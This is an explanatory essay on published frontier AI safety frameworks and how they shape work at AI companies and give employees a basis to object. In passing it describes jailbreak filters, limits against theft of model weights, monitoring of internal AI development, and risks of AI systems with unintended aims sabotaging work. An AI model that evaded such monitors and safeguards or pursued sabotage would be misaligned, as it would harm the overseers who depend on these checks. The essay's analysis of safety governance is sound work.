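# What published AI safety standards do for companies, their employees and outside observers

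## What a published AI safety standard is

A published safety standard is any public document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company states the safety practices it follows, plans or recommends. The main kind is the frontier safety framework, which deals with severe risks from a company's most capable models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which all work in roughly the same way. The company describes a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. It tests whether its models have reached that level and promises stronger safeguards for any that have. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter against misuse or protection of the model's files from theft.

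An AI safety framework is a text that a company writes about itself and can rewrite, so "standard" may seem a generous word for it. Zhu (2026) defends the term in *Silent Revision*, a study of how frameworks change between versions, arguing that frameworks turn the contested idea of catastrophic risk into levels and procedures that people can compare. Still, a framework differs from a law, a technical standard and an ordinary internal rule.

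A published AI safety standard is generally voluntary, whereas a law binds companies whether or not they agree to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens by describing itself as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks", and Anthropic uses separate documents where the law requires something different. OpenAI (2026) made the same split in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under Californian and European rules and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach, including practices that no law requires. The distinction between voluntary standards and law is less clear than it was, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

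Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where committees of experts from many countries negotiate a text that thousands of firms then use. Independent auditors can certify a firm against some of these standards. One is ISO 27001, on managing information security, which Anthropic (2026) cites on its policy page as a model for part of its own security programme. The Responsible Scaling Policy itself has no comparable process of negotiation or certification. Anthropic's board approves the text, and the company concedes that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of its risk assessments.

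A published standard can have the same wording as an internal rule and bind the same staff, but people outside the company can also read it. In February 2026 Anthropic circulated a new version of its rules for reporting breaches of the policy and protecting the people who report them. It posted the document publicly, unchanged, on 24 March. A journalist or a former employee could then compare the rules with what the company did.

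### The parts of a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper lists nine recurring elements, though only half of the documents contain all nine. One row of Anthropic's current policy, in effect since July 2026, shows how the main parts fit together.

Companies start every framework by choosing which risks it will cover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattack capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, while a minority also cover subjects such as large-scale discrimination. Anthropic's table lists four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with aims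 their developers did not intend, and the automation of research.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For known weapons, an AI system reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The threshold contains no number, so whether a system meets it depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted.

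Other companies set similar thresholds at different levels. OpenAI's version, as reproduced by METR, concerns meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. In Google DeepMind's 2025 text, the threshold concerns how much additional harm actors with low to medium resources could do, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could in principle cross one of these thresholds without crossing another.

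A safety standard does not always specify its tests in advance. Anthropic's first policy did, but in October 2024 the company dropped that approach, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks or set off alarms too early. It began to require a reasoned case that a model was still far enough from the threshold, and now writes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much access to the model helped novices, tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Someone then has to judge whether the results show that the model gives significant help. A test that fails to draw out a model's full abilities makes the model look safer than it is, and METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks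 address this problem by stating an intention to draw those abilities out.

Next come the safeguards. For known weapons Anthropic says that it will maintain or improve a set of protections it already runs, under the label ASL-3 (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). They include:

- classifier guards, which are separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers
- exemptions from those guards for trusted users, with access controls around them
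- red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguards on purpose, and bounties for outsiders who find jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get a model past its restrictions
- security controls, among other things against theft of the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain safeguards for deployed models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. These are if-then commitments, in which the company promises that if a model can do X, the company will have Y in place before going further. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

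At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough. They approve each risk report, a periodic public assessment of the risk from the company's models, including models used only internally. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, normally receive the report afterwards. Their explicit consent is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

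The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the leading companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Decision authority is clear enough at Anthropic, but the problem is that it lies with the people who run the business.

The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and to log the differences. No outsider can veto a change. Revisions are frequent, so anyone who wants to hold a company to its framework has to specify which version they mean. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. Zhu collected 43 texts from twelve companies. The count includes files that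 a company replaced with altered ones without changing the version label.

### Commitments, plans, recommendations and descriptions

Frameworks mix four kinds of statement, and a reader who takes them all for promises will misjudge what the company owes.

Anthropic's statement "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is a commitment. It names an actor, an action and a deadline, so readers can tell if the company breaks it. Anthropic missed a similar deadline under its first policy, which called for tests every three months. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. It extended the interval to six months in the next version, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work.

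A plan can be worded like a commitment. In the row on automated research, in the column for the company's plans, Anthropic says it will "achieve an 'eyes on everything' state for our internal AI development", which means logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour. Anthropic gives more detail on much of that column in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Missing one of these goals is embarrassing, and Anthropic must report it, but it is not a breach. Anthropic's own wording blurs the distinction, since a footnote to the plan column calls its contents "commitments".

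The neighbouring column holds recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic has kept separate from its own plans since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. For known weapons, Anthropic writes that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument that" individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, through either the developer's products or stolen weights. Anthropic expects to meet this test itself. But it writes of the recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so it would not be breaking a promise if it fell short of them.

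Last, some statements describe present practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one near the top: "We currently focus this work on three areas of frontier capability". Such a statement can be true or false, but taken literally, it doesn't commit the company to continuing the practice.

Zhu takes a stricter view and counts present-tense statements of practice as commitments of the strongest grade, because policy documents state standing rules in the present tense. This is plainly right for some sentences. OpenAI's statement that it does not deploy certain models without safeguards is worded as a description but is clearly a rule. The word "currently", however, suggests that a sentence only describes present practice. Anthropic's arrangement for its risk reports falls between a rule and a description. The company will either keep its practice in line with the safeguards it has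 described or track and report noteworthy deviations.

Commitments also vary in strength. Zhu ranks them from "must" down to "may", and some frameworks use the weaker terms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced its 2025 framework as an outline of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

### Origins

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and four more signed later.

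METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at one point listed twelve published frameworks and six signatories that had produced none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Most of the twelve were recent. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled in 2025. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. Since then, the growth has come from companies revising their existing frameworks.

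### What the first policies were for

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original proposal and later joined Anthropic, gives three goals for the first policies. One was to create forcing functions, which are public targets that make a company do work it would otherwise postpone. If a company has announced that a certain kind of model is unsafe without certain protections, it will be embarrassed to build that model without them, so its employees will hurry to get them ready. Another was to try out practices that regulation could later require, since lawmakers find it easier to require what several large companies have already tried or at least endorsed. The third was to improve shared knowledge of the risks by having companies tie their tests to specific accounts of how a model could cause harm.

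On this account, none of the goals requires a promise that a company can never take back, and a voluntary halt to AI development was not a central aim. The account is the recollection of a participant who later led the 2026 rewrite that loosened the promises in Anthropic's policy. People who read the early versions had reason to expect more. In its changelog for October 2024, Anthropic described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

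The goals have different audiences. A forcing function works within the company, on the managers who set priorities and the teams whose work the target depends on. Regulation and shared knowledge depend on outsiders, including officials, researchers, journalists, rival companies and the public. Employees are a third audience, unusual because they can both read the published text and see the daily practice. Under its current policy, Anthropic gives at least 200 employees its unredacted risk reports.

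### Effect and decoupling

The counterfactual effect of a standard is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the standard, but observers can see only what it did. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals, illustrates the difficulty. In February 2026, the company set a goal of developing an in-house method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by the target date of 1 January 2027. It reports finishing on 6 October 2026.

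By its own assessment, Anthropic met a public goal almost three months early. Publishing the goal may not have contributed, since a company whose filters are under constant attack has reason to build such a tool anyway. It would help to know whether the work sped up after publication, or what staff put aside to do it. A comparison with a similar company that had published nothing would also help, but companies that publish ambitious goals may already care more about safety, which would make the standard seem more effective than it is.

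When a standard describes what a company already does, publishing it doesn't change the company's behavior at first. It can have an effect later, if the company wants to drop the practice but finds it awkward to do so publicly. Much the same is true of Anthropic's commitment to maintain protections it already had.

Decoupling means adopting a rule on paper while leaving daily practice unchanged. The idea comes from the sociology of organisations, mainly from the work of John Meyer and Brian Rowan and of Nils Brunsson. Zhu applies it to AI frameworks after finding that when companies described their own revisions, they were more likely to leave out weakened commitments than strengthened ones. This is evidence of how companies present their texts, and Zhu draws no conclusion from it about their motives. Establishing full decoupling would require comparing a company's daily practice with its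 written rules.

Perfect compliance does not prove that a standard had an effect, because a company may follow its framework fully, with no decoupling between policy and practice, and still do only what it would have done anyway. A standard can also change what a company does even when the company fails to comply. Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months but tests them every five. If it would have tested only once a year without the promise, the standard has still more than doubled how often it tests.

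## How a public target directs work inside a company

Some safety work belongs to no single team, so it tends to be delayed. Anthropic describes it in its current policy as work that "requires collaboration (and in some cases sacrifices) from multiple parts of the company" and that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Companies use public targets to push themselves to do this work anyway.

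The argument that a public target can direct work inside a company has four premises. First, the company declares the goal publicly, so it can't drop it quietly. Second, everyone inside knows that the leaders back the goal, so an engineer who needs help from another department doesn't first have to convince that department that it matters. Third, missing the goal would embarrass those leaders, which gives them a reason to step in when the work slips. Fourth, the staff can reach the goal, so effort spent on it doesn't look wasted. If all four premises hold, people and money should move towards the goal without outside enforcement.

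Holden Karnofsky, whose account of Anthropic is the main evidence for the argument, thinks that most of the pressure came from shared knowledge inside the company. Everybody knew that the goal was official, so anyone who endangered it met resistance and might see the matter go up to senior management. A firm memo from the chief executive could create some of that knowledge without the goal being published. Beyond that, publishing mainly makes a goal harder to change, and Anthropic does not think every goal needs to be published. In spring 2026 the company reviewed how long it keeps customers' data, then chose not to publish a dated goal for the follow-up project because, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions".

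Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it and joined full-time in January 2025, working under the Responsible Scaling Officer. He describes three efforts, only one of which went well.

### Filters against jailbreaks

Anthropic promised its ASL-3 safeguards, including resistance to jailbreaks, well before it had them in place. In October 2024 it published plans for four layers of defense against jailbreaks: access controls suited to each group of users, filters that score a conversation as it happens, slower and more thorough models that check it afterwards, and a procedure for patching any that get through.

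Anthropic labelled these plans non-binding, but they served a firmer commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That commitment was still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company switched the safeguards on in May 2025.

Karnofsky writes that researchers took up Constitutional Classifiers, the filters at the centre of the system, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and adjust those systems whenever the filters changed. Customers complained when a filter blocked harmless requests, and staff had to answer them and decide who should get an exemption. Partner companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The people doing this work had different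 managers, other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with staff in many departments, and teams asked Karnofsky what the published commitments required of them.

He concludes that Anthropic's models now resist jailbreaks on these subjects better than they would have without something very much like the policy. Otherwise, he imagines, some people at the company would care about the problem and others wouldn't, and the protection would end up weak because so many pieces have to work at once.

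This claim that the policy made a difference is more believable than most such claims, because filters cost money to run and irritate paying customers, so commercial motives mostly weigh against building them. Anthropic notes that some other companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons, but those companies had Anthropic's example to follow, and Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging them. Their filters therefore may not show that Anthropic would have built its own without the policy.

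The target had the whole company's attention, but coverage still had a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractor chats went without the filters for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. Perhaps nobody took responsibility for contractors because the target drew everyone's attention to customers.

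### Security

The ASL-3 package also included protection for model weights. Here too the policy set off a company-wide effort, and Karnofsky credits it with building Anthropic's capacity for security work faster. He is less sure that the capacity went to the right place. Much of it went into a few measures, above all limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. A large model's weights take up a lot of storage, so these limits make copying them slow and give defenders time to notice. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller work, the many small fixes that protect against all sorts of attack, not only weight theft.

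A detailed public plan didn't prevent this. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 listed security controls under seventeen headings, many of them routine, such as patching staff computers and keeping a software inventory. The list did not include limits on outgoing data. Staff seem to have worked from the headline goal of protecting the weights and picked the measures that looked most likely to achieve it.

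They also disagreed about the goal. Some believed even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. He thinks the company would probably have met the looser one even without the limits on outgoing data.

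On 14 May 2025 Anthropic settled the question with a footnote that excluded sophisticated insiders in general from the standard. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change made the written standard easier to meet in the same month that the company declared it met.

### Preparing for the next level

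Work on the next level, ASL-4, never gained the same momentum. Anthropic had specified ASL-3 in some detail but deliberately left the later levels mostly undefined. Staff generally took them to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps also resisting jailbreaks by those attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need these protections within about two years.

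Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get there in time except by pausing AI development, possibly for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same. A report by the research institute RAND, which Anthropic cites, supports him on the hardest version of the problem. It found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up, which is a smaller step than halting development.

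Staff working towards a goal like ASL-4 could try approaches that were unlikely to work and would probably waste time and money, or they could make gradual improvements and hope the requirement never took effect. The urgency of the ASL-3 effort disappeared. The policy also created pressure to judge that models were not dangerous enough to cross a threshold, because crossing it would trigger requirements that nobody knew how to meet.

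Karnofsky mainly blames the size of the goal, but its vagueness could have mattered as much. A manager can't easily set tasks and deadlines for a standard the company hasn't written yet, as they could for an instruction like "run these filters on every product". ASL-3 was both easier and better specified than ASL-4, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered more.

### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

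Karnofsky concludes from these cases that a public target works best when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. "Robustly beneficial" means that the company would still be glad it had pursued the goal even if the goal took more resources, or helped less, than expected.

A public target has to be ambitious to change what a company does. If Anthropic would have met the looser security standard without its most prominent security project, that standard gave nobody a reason to start the project. The jailbreak goal was harder, and people in many departments had to change what they were doing. Ambition alone is not enough, however, because ASL-4 was the most ambitious of the three targets and produced the least urgency.

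Whether a goal is achievable often becomes clear only afterwards. Karnofsky admits that he and others set the early goals by asking what protections would make the risk low, not what was feasible. They assumed that companies would object to anything impossible and that some of the hard goals might turn out to be possible, as the jailbreak goal did. The advice to "choose an achievable target" is therefore useful only to the extent that someone can judge beforehand what is achievable.

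Anthropic now tries to make that judgement. When it drew up its roadmap in early 2026, the drafters asked who would have to work on each goal and whether those people thought it feasible, and the company states its confidence in many of the goals. It also divided the distant security problem into smaller pieces. One was to plan and prototype, at very small scale, a research environment under extreme security, partly to learn how much this would reduce productivity. Another was to build a tool for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would expose an attacker who had tampered with the model.

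Anthropic (2026) reports that it "broadly achieved" both by its September deadline, though it gave little attention to the physical security controls in the original plan. People were again making progress on a problem that had seemed hopeless, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's condition. But the new goals were more specific as well as more feasible, so the doubt about ASL-4 remains.

None of the three original efforts clearly meets the condition of robust benefit. Karnofsky is unsure whether the jailbreak goal deserved all the energy it got, because strong protection on a few subjects may be worth less than moderate protection on many, and the researchers might have found something better to do. He now doubts that protecting the model weights was the right security priority. He thinks protection as strong as ASL-4 would be desirable if everyone had it, but that Anthropic should not have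 slowed down alone to get it. By his own account, then, even the success story shows only that a public target can get something difficult done, not whether it was worth doing.

A later goal failed this condition more clearly. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. In February 2026, the company set a goal of systematically checking that its training followed this document. Staff ran the planned check on a representative sample of training data and found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught, so the company stopped running it routinely and retired the goal in October.

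### The effect of having to write

A published standard also requires people to write documents. In May 2025 Anthropic prepared a safeguards report for its board and the public, explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky worked on it. The drafters had to gather information from across the company, and this helped them see much more clearly where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument the rest depended on.

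After the report was published, when staff discussed exempting a customer from the filters or changing how they worked, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky likes this because it discourages changes that raise the risk without forbidding them. It also doesn't require the company to promise anything about the future, only to expect that it will have to explain its decisions later.

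Anthropic's risk reports must now generally account for such changes, and the February 2026 report covers them under their own heading.

After writing a pilot risk report and working with two teams of reviewers, Anthropic substantially revised its account of how a model with bad aims could cause harm. The company says the exercise also supported changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful to its actual reasoning and easier to monitor. This is stronger evidence that drafting affects a company's work than the safeguards report provides, because Anthropic changed its practice as well as its understanding, although "supported" leaves room for other causes.

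Reviewers can also affect the text. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and published two reviews, one of the report as METR first received it and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers can therefore see what the review process changed.

A company can recognize a weakness without being obliged to fix it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praises the August 2026 report for disclosing a good deal that Anthropic could have kept private, but complains that at several points the company concedes a version of an objection without changing its conclusion.

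### Objections to public targets

A public target can displace better safety work, because the people a policy keeps busy are often those who would otherwise choose the most useful work to do. Karnofsky gives Anthropic's security effort as a likely example. One reply is that a company can correct its priorities and use public targets for routine work too. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its secure research environment from 15 May to 30 September and moved the resources to a goal called "Leveling up across the board". That goal, due in July 2027, is a long list of ordinary security improvements, much like the work Karnofsky thinks the company had neglected.

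A target has less force if managers can postpone it whenever they see something better. Anthropic says it will strive not to lower goals simply because it can't achieve them, but outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for why a date moved.

Another objection, which Karnofsky raises, is that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. A milder version of this happened in Anthropic's first year under the policy. The company ran its required tests, but some of them left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low.

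Karnofsky thinks wording alone isn't enough. A policy works where some employees believe in it, and he expects less gaming when the goal makes sense to the people who have to meet it. A company can also define success by a result that is hard to fake, as Anthropic did with its goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. The company tested its automated system on eight questions against each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied it in the other, and it took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. The result is impressive, but the comparison covered only filters for biological weapons, and the goal had also included chemical weapons.

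Anthropic also decided for itself that it had passed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object more generally to the company setting its own goals, judging its own progress and choosing what to redact. They suggest that it could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. This would be useful because it would let people test the central claim of the forcing-function argument, that companies move staff and money when they announce a target.

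Colleagues may also come to resent a policy, and the people who defend it, if it demands a lot of work for a modest gain in safety. Karnofsky therefore wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible for the burden they place on the business. Critics answer that a company that weighs safety against business will keep finding reasons to favour business, and that strict promises exist to prevent this. Karnofsky grants that the worry is fair, within limits. In the post on the August report, thezvi argues that companies should accept some real disadvantages to honour a rule even after they come to think it foolish.

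Much of this disagreement depends on who is running the company. Flexible targets suit people who already want to reduce risk and need help getting their colleagues to cooperate. They do little at a company where no one values safety, and Karnofsky doesn't think any policy, however well written, could improve such a company.

The same disagreement runs through the debate over the roadmap, which replaced the old promise to delay models until the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund point out that this promise had put more of the company's reputation at risk if it went ahead without adequate protection. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the new goals are not commitments even in name. Karnofsky replies that staff never sacrificed everything else to the old policy, and that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews still give people a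 strong reason to meet the new goals. He compares the company to a runner who goes faster when chasing a personal best than the world record. But he calls the question open, and people inside Anthropic have argued about it.

### How far to trust the account

Most of this evidence comes from Karnofsky, who has a stake because he helped design the policy and works for the company. In an earlier essay, *What AI companies can do today to help*, he disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and owned equity in it. He also wrote there that companies' safety commitments should generally be non-binding. So he did not invent his case against rigid promises to excuse the rewrite, though it also did not come purely from his experience at Anthropic. He credits the old policy with a success and finds its worst faults in the parts he went on to replace.

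Some of what he writes is awkward for him, which makes it easier to believe. He accepts part of the blame for the emphasis on model weights, and he doubts the value of the project that best supports his argument. He gives no numbers, though, such as how many people moved to the filters and when. Anthropic officially agrees that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", but a company's assessment of its own policy is not independent confirmation.

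OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable accounts of which projects their frameworks sped up. Former employees have spoken out mostly about larger matters. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he was worried about unsafe development practices and about people underestimating what AI can do. Karnofsky's claim about the filters could be right even if these warnings are entirely right.

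Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). About six weeks later, Anthropic retired the goal on its constitution, the only goal listed under alignment in its roadmap. The only new target was to keep the published constitution up to date, and the company said it was still considering which goals would be most effective.

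## How employees use a published standard to argue for safety

Employees who think management has made a dangerous decision can cite a published standard to argue for changing it, just as a company's leaders can use a public target to motivate their staff.

### One objection, with and without a rule

Suppose a team at an AI company tests whether a model can help people make biological weapons, and engineers then train the model further. One of the testers learns this on a Thursday, and the model is due out on Monday. She wants to run the tests again, which would take a week.

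If the company has no written rule, an employee worried about a model's safety can offer only her own judgement. Her manager might answer that the model's extra training was minor and that a large customer is waiting, and he may well be right. She can go over his head, but she would be asking a senior person to prefer her opinion to his. Some of her colleagues may share her worry, but none of them knows how many others do, so each has a reason to keep quiet.

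Suppose a company's published framework promises to test the version it releases and names an officer who decides whether the results are good enough. A tester who notices that the results come from an earlier version can quote that promise in an email and ask whether the officer has approved the release on the basis of those results. Her manager then has to show that the release fits the rule, by repeating the tests or getting the officer to accept the old ones, whereas without the rule she would have to show that the model is dangerous. Her colleagues have read the same framework and know that everyone else has too, so it takes less courage to back her. If the release goes ahead anyway, she can report a breach of a particular clause, which is harder to dismiss than a difference of opinion.

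An internal rule could give employees most of the same support when they argue for safety. But a manager can't quietly drop a published rule the week of a release, and he has to consider how the release would look to an outsider who has read the rule.

The tester's case depends heavily on the standard's wording. If the company had promised only "appropriate testing", her manager could call the old tests appropriate, and they would again have only their opinions to argue from.

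The closest thing to a recorded success comes from Holden Karnofsky, who describes Anthropic staff reminding one another, in routine decisions rather than confrontations, that they would have to explain any change to the safeguards in the next public update. Successes are hard to find partly because a company that changes its plans after an employee objects rarely announces it, whereas employees who are overruled sometimes resign and talk to reporters. The public cases therefore probably make standards look less useful to employees than they are.

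### Where a report of a breach goes

Some frameworks set out how employees can raise such a complaint. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, staff "may anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of any potential instances of noncompliance". Anthropic promised to investigate reports, protect the staff who make them from retaliation, and have the officer update the board on substantial cases. The officer also helps decide whether a model is safe enough, so a complaint may well concern the officer's own conduct. Anthropic promised a way for staff to take those complaints to members of the board.

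OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee "raise concerns about potential violations of this policy", or about how the company implements it, under a separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct any breach it confirms. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. The right to see results may be more useful than the complaints procedure, because an employee who doesn't know what the tests found can't tell whether anyone has broken the rules.

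OpenAI's nonprofit board also has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that its questions had held up others, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The reasons are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether an employee's warning prompted either delay. The campaign also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff for this work. A complaint that reaches the board may not be investigated if nobody there has time.

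### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work, where compute means the computing power needed to train and run models. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to the promised amount. The company reset the team's regular allocation every quarter and kept it far lower. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. According to Tech Brew's summary, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1–2%.

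The pledge had a number and a deadline, but according to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that had received 1% after a year had no grounds to complain yet. Refusing a request therefore broke no clear rule, and the researchers had to argue for each request on its merits.

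OpenAI had also based its pledge only on the computing power it had secured by July 2023. As the company bought more chips, the promised amount became a smaller share of the total, which should have made the pledge easier to keep.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win the argument for more.

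So the team had relied on an influential colleague, and the published figure did not make up for losing him. The pledge was more useful afterwards to former staff and reporters, who could compare what the team received with a number OpenAI had chosen itself. Leike did not use the pledge in his parting advice to colleagues. He told them he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed (Goldman, 2024).

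### The Right to Warn letter

Kahn's sources asked him not to name them, some because they feared losing their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company or mentioning that the ban existed, and those who did could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

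In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it mainly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

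The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI had published a framework six months earlier, and Google DeepMind had published one only weeks before. But a framework about dangerous models gives employees little help if they can't safely talk about it, and the signatories asked for protection that the existing frameworks didn't provide. Anthropic later included a version of the first request in its policy, promising not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

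### Pacing the Frontier

The letter of 28 July 2026 had many more signatories and was far less rebellious. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

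The AI workers who signed the letter described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone without risking losing its lead to less cautious rivals. The workers could not have obtained what they did ask for by citing a company's framework, because even a company that keeps every promise in its framework has no control over its competitors. One signatory, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, wrote that AI's risks were "too consequential to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone".

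Published company positions made it easier to sign the letter. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI began his comment with OpenAI's statement that humans should stay in control of AI development and that democratic processes should decide its pace, and said he strongly agreed. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which suggests that many still saw some risk in signing, though people have other reasons to stay anonymous.

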